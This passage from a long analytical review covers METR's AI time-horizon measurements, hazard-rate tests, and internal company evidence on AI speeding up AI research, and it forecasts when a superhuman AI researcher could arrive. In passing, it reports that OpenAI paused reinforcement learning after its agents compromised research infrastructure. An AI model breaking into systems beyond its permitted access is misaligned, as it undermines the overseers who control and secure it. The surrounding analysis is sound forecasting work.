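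So the flat stretch, where extra length adds little difficulty, can't explain why METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. Models' estimated abilities have also grown faster, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only crossed that stretch.

The same finding means that METR's chart could fail to show an unbounded horizon. If tasks longer than a month were all equally hard, an agent able to do half of them would have an infinite horizon. A straight line fitted mostly to shorter tasks would still give it a finite one, and the chart could continue along its old exponential. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks beyond the present limit of about 30 hours to stay on the line. The curve could flatten or steepen there. They recommend plotting each task's difficulty against the time it takes humans whenever METR adds longer tasks, because a fit that assumes a straight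 line can't detect either change.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard rate

Long tasks might also add little difficulty if agents became less likely to fail as they went on. Hamilton's and Ord's analyses from early 2026 seemed to show this falling hazard rate, but Zhao proved in November that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, the agent succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. So the risk of failure seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, even though it is constant within each task.

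Running the agent twice on each task helps distinguish the two explanations. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of them. In the mixture, both runs would succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall.

That 45% is also the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, two successful runs of an hour are exactly as likely as one successful run of two hours. Zhao generalises this into a test. If the hazard rate within a task follows a Weibull curve with shape *k*, the chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed equals the chance of a single success at length

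2^(1/*k*) · *t*

If the hazard rate is constant, *k* is 1 and the multiple is 2. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to elapsed time, *k* is 2 and the multiple is 1.4. If *k* is one half, the hazard rate falls and the multiple is 4. The test assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length.

Real tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the AI either always succeeded at the task or always failed. If length alone determined an AI's chance of success, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

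Zhao applied the test to METR's data. Among the 20 AIs with enough data in the newer release, the median multiple was about 1.6, which suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any AI. The evidence for a rising rate is less solid. It was clear in the basic analysis for nine of the ten agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, but for none of them when Zhao included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Some runs may also have shared technical faults, which would make their outcomes match more often and bias the result towards a rising rate.

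### Why the first steps have to be the same

Even repeated runs can't settle the question, because METR's short and long tasks differ in more than length. Estimating a hazard rate from them requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it gets through the first hour 80% of the time and, when it does, the second hour 90% of the time, so it succeeds at 72% of them. Comparing the two success rates suggests that the risk of failure rises from 10% in the first hour to 20% in the second. Within the two-hour tasks, however, the risk falls from 20% to 10%.

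Researchers can rarely detect this error from scores given only at the end of a task. They have to build a long task that begins with the same steps as a short one, and check whether the agent is still correct when the shared steps end. Zhao did this in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and tests. The first was the one in which Qwen3-8B did worse on 24 calculations when 24 more followed, and the other three varied the settings, the prompt and the model.

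For each chain of calculations, the model received a starting number and two lists, *a* and *b*. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next number in *a* and add the next number in *b*. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each version of a chain eight times. The next table shows by how many percentage points the model's accuracy on the shared first steps fell when it had to do twice as many steps.

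| Experiment | Model | Steps | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Second, more random answers | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

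With the recommended settings in the second experiment, Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate up to step 18 whether the task ended at step 24 or went on to step 48. On steps 19 to 24, it failed 1.8% of the time in the shorter version and 13.4% of the time in the longer one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was less accurate in the longer version on earlier steps as well.

These losses add to the ordinary risk from doing more steps. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of the short task right in 87% of runs. At a constant hazard rate, it should have completed at least 76% of the 48-step tasks, but Zhao's figures imply that it completed at most 22%. Part of the shortfall comes from the shared steps, and the rest from a higher error rate in the second half.

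### The part played by longer inputs

A 48-step task requires the model to produce more answers and read longer lists than a 24-step task does. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the answers.

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more answers lowered it by only 1.3, which may be noise. An extra sentence telling the model to stop halfway seemed to raise accuracy by about 3 points, so the total drop was 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, or short pieces of text, far fewer than researchers usually use to study long inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the request for more answers lowered it by 11.4. Some of that 11.4-point drop came from runs that gave no usable answer, but about 8 points remained when Zhao excluded those runs.

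Longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write longer chains of reasoning, so the experiments can't show whether it had trouble finding the right number in a list or lost track of its own reasoning.

Dividing the task removed most of the problem. When Zhao asked Qwen3-8B for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. This supports splitting long projects into short ones, provided someone knows that the intermediate result is correct, which is easy in arithmetic but often hard elsewhere.

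The experiments give a concrete case in which a doubling of length becomes harder, but their conditions differ greatly from those at the horizons in dispute. Both models are small, and neither used tools. An agent working on software can open the file it needs instead of keeping every number in its prompt. Nobody knows whether tasks that take people longer also give agents longer or more demanding material at the start. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a similar weakness disappeared in models trained to reason, although the models that Zhao tested already had such training.

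The paper establishes only that the falling hazard rates of early 2026 are no longer a reason to expect very long tasks to add little risk. Benchmark designers could find out how much risk they add by recording whether agents are still correct at fixed points, and by building long tasks that begin with complete short ones.

### Errors in the human times

All these analyses rely on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes as substantially uncertain. METR typically has about four human attempts per task. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded. Expert estimates are more common for the long tasks, as Cotra noted in March.

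On 29 November, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that includes this uncertainty in the estimates of horizons and doubling times. This made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

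The doubling times still changed by less than 10%. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, the whole trend moves up by 1.2 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, the trend would reach any given threshold about five months earlier.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, an error that might change the doubling time. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The one-hour group would have needed 32 hours for the longer tasks, so a rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 would be five doublings instead of four. If that rise took 16 months, the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of four.

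Such a bias would also affect the search for easier doublings, because correcting it would spread the same increase in difficulty over more doublings and make *f* flatter at the long end. If experts' guesses for the longest tasks are too high, correcting them would make *f* steeper there. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether stronger people did the harder tasks.

There is even less agreement about 80% horizons, which AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model start from. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts these horizons at roughly a tenth of METR's figures, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower an agent's average more than the easy ones raise it. For example, if an agent has an 80% chance on a typical task, an easier task that raises its log-odds by 2 gives it a 97% chance, and a harder one that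 lowers them by 2 gives it a 35% chance. The average is only 66%. If the agent has a 50% chance on a typical task, the two effects cancel out.

METR, however, found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. The two results can differ by a factor of 20, or more than four doublings. Moss estimates that using the lower figures would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because they shift the whole trend. But Moss also treats the human times as exactly known, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow, which could matter a lot.

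### Whether "easier" has a unit

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, raised a more basic objection in August 2026. Saying that one doubling is easier than another requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of ability. Degrees Celsius provide such a scale for temperature, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI provides one for ability. For example, someone who gets six answers right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

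Nguyen and Fithian's scale has equal units in one sense, because each extra unit of ability raises an AI's log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. Lewis accepts that such a scale can measure how likely a model is to pass a set of tests, but denies that it measures what people mean by ability, which could be related to test results in almost any way that keeps the order the same.

Suppose tasks of one, two, four and eight hours have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the log-odds scale, so that every doubling is equally hard. If real difficulty is the square of these numbers (1, 4, 9, 16), each doubling is harder than the last. If it is the square root (1, 1.4, 1.7, 2), each doubling is easier. All three scales rank the tasks in the same order, and with suitable formulas they predict exactly the same successes and failures. The nearly straight line from half an hour to a day therefore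 shows equally hard doublings only if log-odds are the right unit.

Lewis makes a similar point about the horizon itself. A model's horizon doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in its total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score look explosive when graphed as horizons. If hours were units of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a greater advance than all AI progress before it, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that horizons may grow exponentially because people's completion times grow exponentially as tasks become harder for them.

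Lewis also questions whether the Epoch Capabilities Index independently confirms the speed-up of 2024. Many new benchmarks for coding, mathematics and reasoning appeared around then, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older benchmarks. METR's tasks may also separate models more sharply at the point where they change from single steps to longer pieces of work. Steady progress would then seem to speed up on both measures at about the same time. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and it can't fully explain the speed-up if the doubling time has kept falling since 2024.

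The dispute over dates doesn't depend on a unit of ability, however. Months and hours have equal units, so a forecaster can say that the horizon used to double in seven months and now doubles in four. Computing power also has equal units, so the claim that each doubling needs less computation than the last has a definite meaning. But a forecaster has to choose a scale for ability before using the argument from skills, which bases the next doubling time on how much ability the doubling seems to require.

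Equal success rates also stay equal under any change of scale. If every agent does as well on year-long tasks as on week-long ones, the two are equally hard on all of Lewis's possible scales, and extra length no longer adds difficulty over that range. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes nearly meets this condition, so it is a firmer finding than the straight line after it. Looking for another flat stretch among long tasks would take many tasks well above 30 hours, with human times accurate enough to distinguish a week's work from a month's. Kinniment and colleagues have begun to add such tasks, but most of their human times are still estimates.

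## Evidence from inside the AI companies, autumn 2026

AI companies can see how agents do on the tasks their own researchers give them every day, which METR can't. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on such tasks, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The published figures suggest that agents finish much shorter pieces of real work than METR's horizons imply. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that agents are already speeding up the research that produces their successors.

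### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

For *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded at each of its researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

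In OpenAI's records, success rates generally rose at several task lengths from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person stepped in at least once. METR's agents work alone, so a success in OpenAI's records can be weaker evidence of what an agent can do by itself than a success on METR's tasks.

OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The success rates therefore cover only delegated tasks, which may be easier for agents than research as a whole.

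OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

If 46% is the success rate at around three hours, the 50% horizon for unaided work is a little over two hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, nearly 20 times as long. In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days. That is compatible with the 46% figure, which covers only unaided work, because the intern works under human direction.

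### Naam's comparison

Naam compares internal time horizons from OpenAI and Google with those that benchmarks would predict. Because METR hasn't measured every model, he estimates the predicted horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows how many times longer the predicted horizons are than the internal ones, at an 80% success rate.

| Predicted horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
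|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the ECI for a matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A constant 33-fold gap would only push the forecast dates back by about 18 months, or five doublings at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the horizon on software tests could become effectively unbounded while agents still need help with an afternoon's research.

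### How much of the gap is real

One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the best measure to convert from. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes in both comparisons, the estimate for the matching model is about six and a half hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra implies a range of three and a half to eight hours, so the conversion seems roughly right, and an error of five doublings is unlikely.

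METR's own 80% horizons are less certain. Moss's correction cuts them to roughly a tenth, which alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with the estimate for a matching model, but it could explain why the ratios for the best models are higher. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

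The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some of what researchers ask for may be impossible, for instance because the idea doesn't work or the data don't exist. Suppose 19% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must succeed at 99% of the rest. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, its 80% horizon is about 32 times shorter than it would be without the impossible tasks, which is almost exactly Naam's gap. With 10% impossible tasks, the horizon is only about twice as short, and with more than 20%, there is no 80% horizon.

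Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. If 19% of tasks are impossible, it shortens by a factor of 1.7, far too little to explain a nearly twentyfold gap. So impossible tasks may account for much of the gap at 80% but can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the rest of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI base their figures on different people's time. METR times people who are new to the material, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same issues. OpenAI says only that its measure is the time a human would take. If that means one of its own researchers, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, which would remove most of the gap at 50%.

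None of this explains why the gap should grow, but a change in the tasks might. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, and tasks of the same length may also have become messier. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of clear tasks and 40% of messy ones, and a fifth of the tasks are messy. The overall success rate is 80%. If the agents improve to 95% and 60% but half the tasks are now messy, the overall rate falls to 78%. An internal horizon can therefore stay flat while agents get better at both kinds of task. To rule this out, a company would have to give each new generation of agents the same set of past tasks.

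The four-month period was also short and unusual. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

The gap may still be widening because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, as Naam argues. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also see a growing difference between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's November tests of judgment suggest the same. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well, because agents fail at most of the complex inference-code tasks even though a program can usually check whether such code is correct and fast. A task's difficulty for agents evidently depends on more than its length and how easy the result is to check.

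### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the second issue, whether AI speeds up its own development, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

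METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

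The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

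Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the share due to AI, the figure that matters most for feedback acceleration.

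### Other readings of the same scores

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He grants that Anthropic's released models alone could fit that pattern. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found a reading in between. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the data well. The difference matters because a jump happens once. A line through points on both sides of it is steeper than the growth that continues afterwards.

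METR's horizons, taken alone, also give little reason to conclude that progress doubled in speed over the past year. Horizons doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025. If each point on the index is always worth the same number of doublings of the horizon, which may be too simplistic, progress 1.9 times as fast would mean a doubling about every two months, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 would mean a doubling in a little under three. METR's November figure was 3.6 months. However, that figure is an average that includes older models, and it covers only models METR could test, while Anthropic's internal models may be further ahead.

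Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

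The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Google's different answer

A month before METR's report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found the opposite at Google, with no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's October coverage of the report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Argon scored above that trend.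 Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Both companies could be right about themselves. Writing code faster speeds up research only if coding was limiting its pace, and the companies may differ in how well their agents work or in what limits their experiments. It is therefore risky to treat Anthropic's figure as the pace of the whole field.

Google DeepMind's position may also have shifted. In late November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He was talking about models newer than Argon, so his remark doesn't refute the October report. It is also his opinion, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

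### How large AI's contribution would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Because growth in training compute has not sped up, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. With Kwa's figures of fivefold annual growth from algorithms and 2.6-fold growth in computing power, they would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

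Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so raising it two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

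She admits that the result is very uncertain. Staff's estimates of their own speedup have also varied widely, so their agreement with her figure supports it only modestly.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They now focus on a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, every forecaster in the group thought it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

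The main reason was that they estimated from METR's report that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. A simple calculation gives the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to the base of 1. A speedup that large would put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Their own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

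They then tried several ways of extending recent trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

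The February date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because research then sped up less steeply than in most runs that reach 1.7.

None of the first four methods uses a time horizon, and the first three don't include any further acceleration from automation. The new forecast therefore doesn't depend on longer tasks being easier, and someone who rejects the argument from skills could still accept it.

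This result depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company. If AI causes 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speedup from AI is 1.36. If the all-developer pace of 1.4 is right and AI causes 80% of the gain, the speedup is 1.32. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so either figure would have surprised him only slightly. The forecasters wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

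In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### How feedback changes the doubling time

A faster pace of research shortens doubling times even if extending the horizon gets no easier. Suppose each doubling of the horizon requires the same amount of research progress, which takes *D* months at the present pace. If the pace rises *v*-fold, a doubling takes *D*/*v* months.

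A one-off speed-up raises *v* to a new constant level. If the horizon doubles every seven months and research becomes twice as fast, the horizon then doubles every three and a half months. It still grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date.

Feedback keeps raising *v*. If each doubling of the horizon makes research *k* times faster, with *k* above 1, the next doubling takes 1/*k* as long. This is AI 2027's rule with a shrink factor of 1/*k*, except that here every doubling needs the same amount of progress. With *k* = 1.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 11*D* months.

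Feedback doesn't always make the horizon diverge in finite time. If each doubling instead adds a fixed amount to the pace, so that *v* goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, doubling times keep shrinking but their sum grows without limit. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and gives the months needed to reach longer ones.

| Pace of research | 5 doublings (1,280 hours) | 11 doublings (41 working years) | 20 doublings (21,000 working years) | Infinite |
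|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up, seven months per doubling | 35 | 77 | 140 | never |
| Twice as fast from now on | 18 | 39 | 70 | never |
| Twice as fast, then plus a fixed amount per doubling | 15 | 27 | 40 | never |
| Twice as fast, then 10% faster per doubling | 15 | 25 | 33 | 39 |

METR's assessment is evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up, and that AI is a large part of the reason. It doesn't show which of the last three rows comes next, because one year at roughly double the old pace is compatible with all of them.

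But research slows as new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of the horizon gives a company 1.5 times as much research labour, and progress rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation. That alone makes research 22% faster. If the next advance also takes 15% more work to find, the pace still rises by about 6%. If it takes 30% more, the pace falls by about 6%, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Cotra points out that even a steady pace requires growing help from AI, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. An AI that made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving would speed up progress only temporarily.

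Davidson thinks METR's findings show that a moderate gain in capability yields much more research labour than he had believed. They also count against the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes this, so it can't account for a speed-up caused by AI labour. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the acceleration later, a version of the bottleneck view that Davidson had always found more plausible. He also sees slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

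On balance, he raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all AI research, but he thinks it could still go either way. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast. A one-off speedup of that size would shorten METR's latest doubling time from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8 months. A 40-hour horizon would then pass 40 working years in 13 to 20 months, but it would never become infinite.
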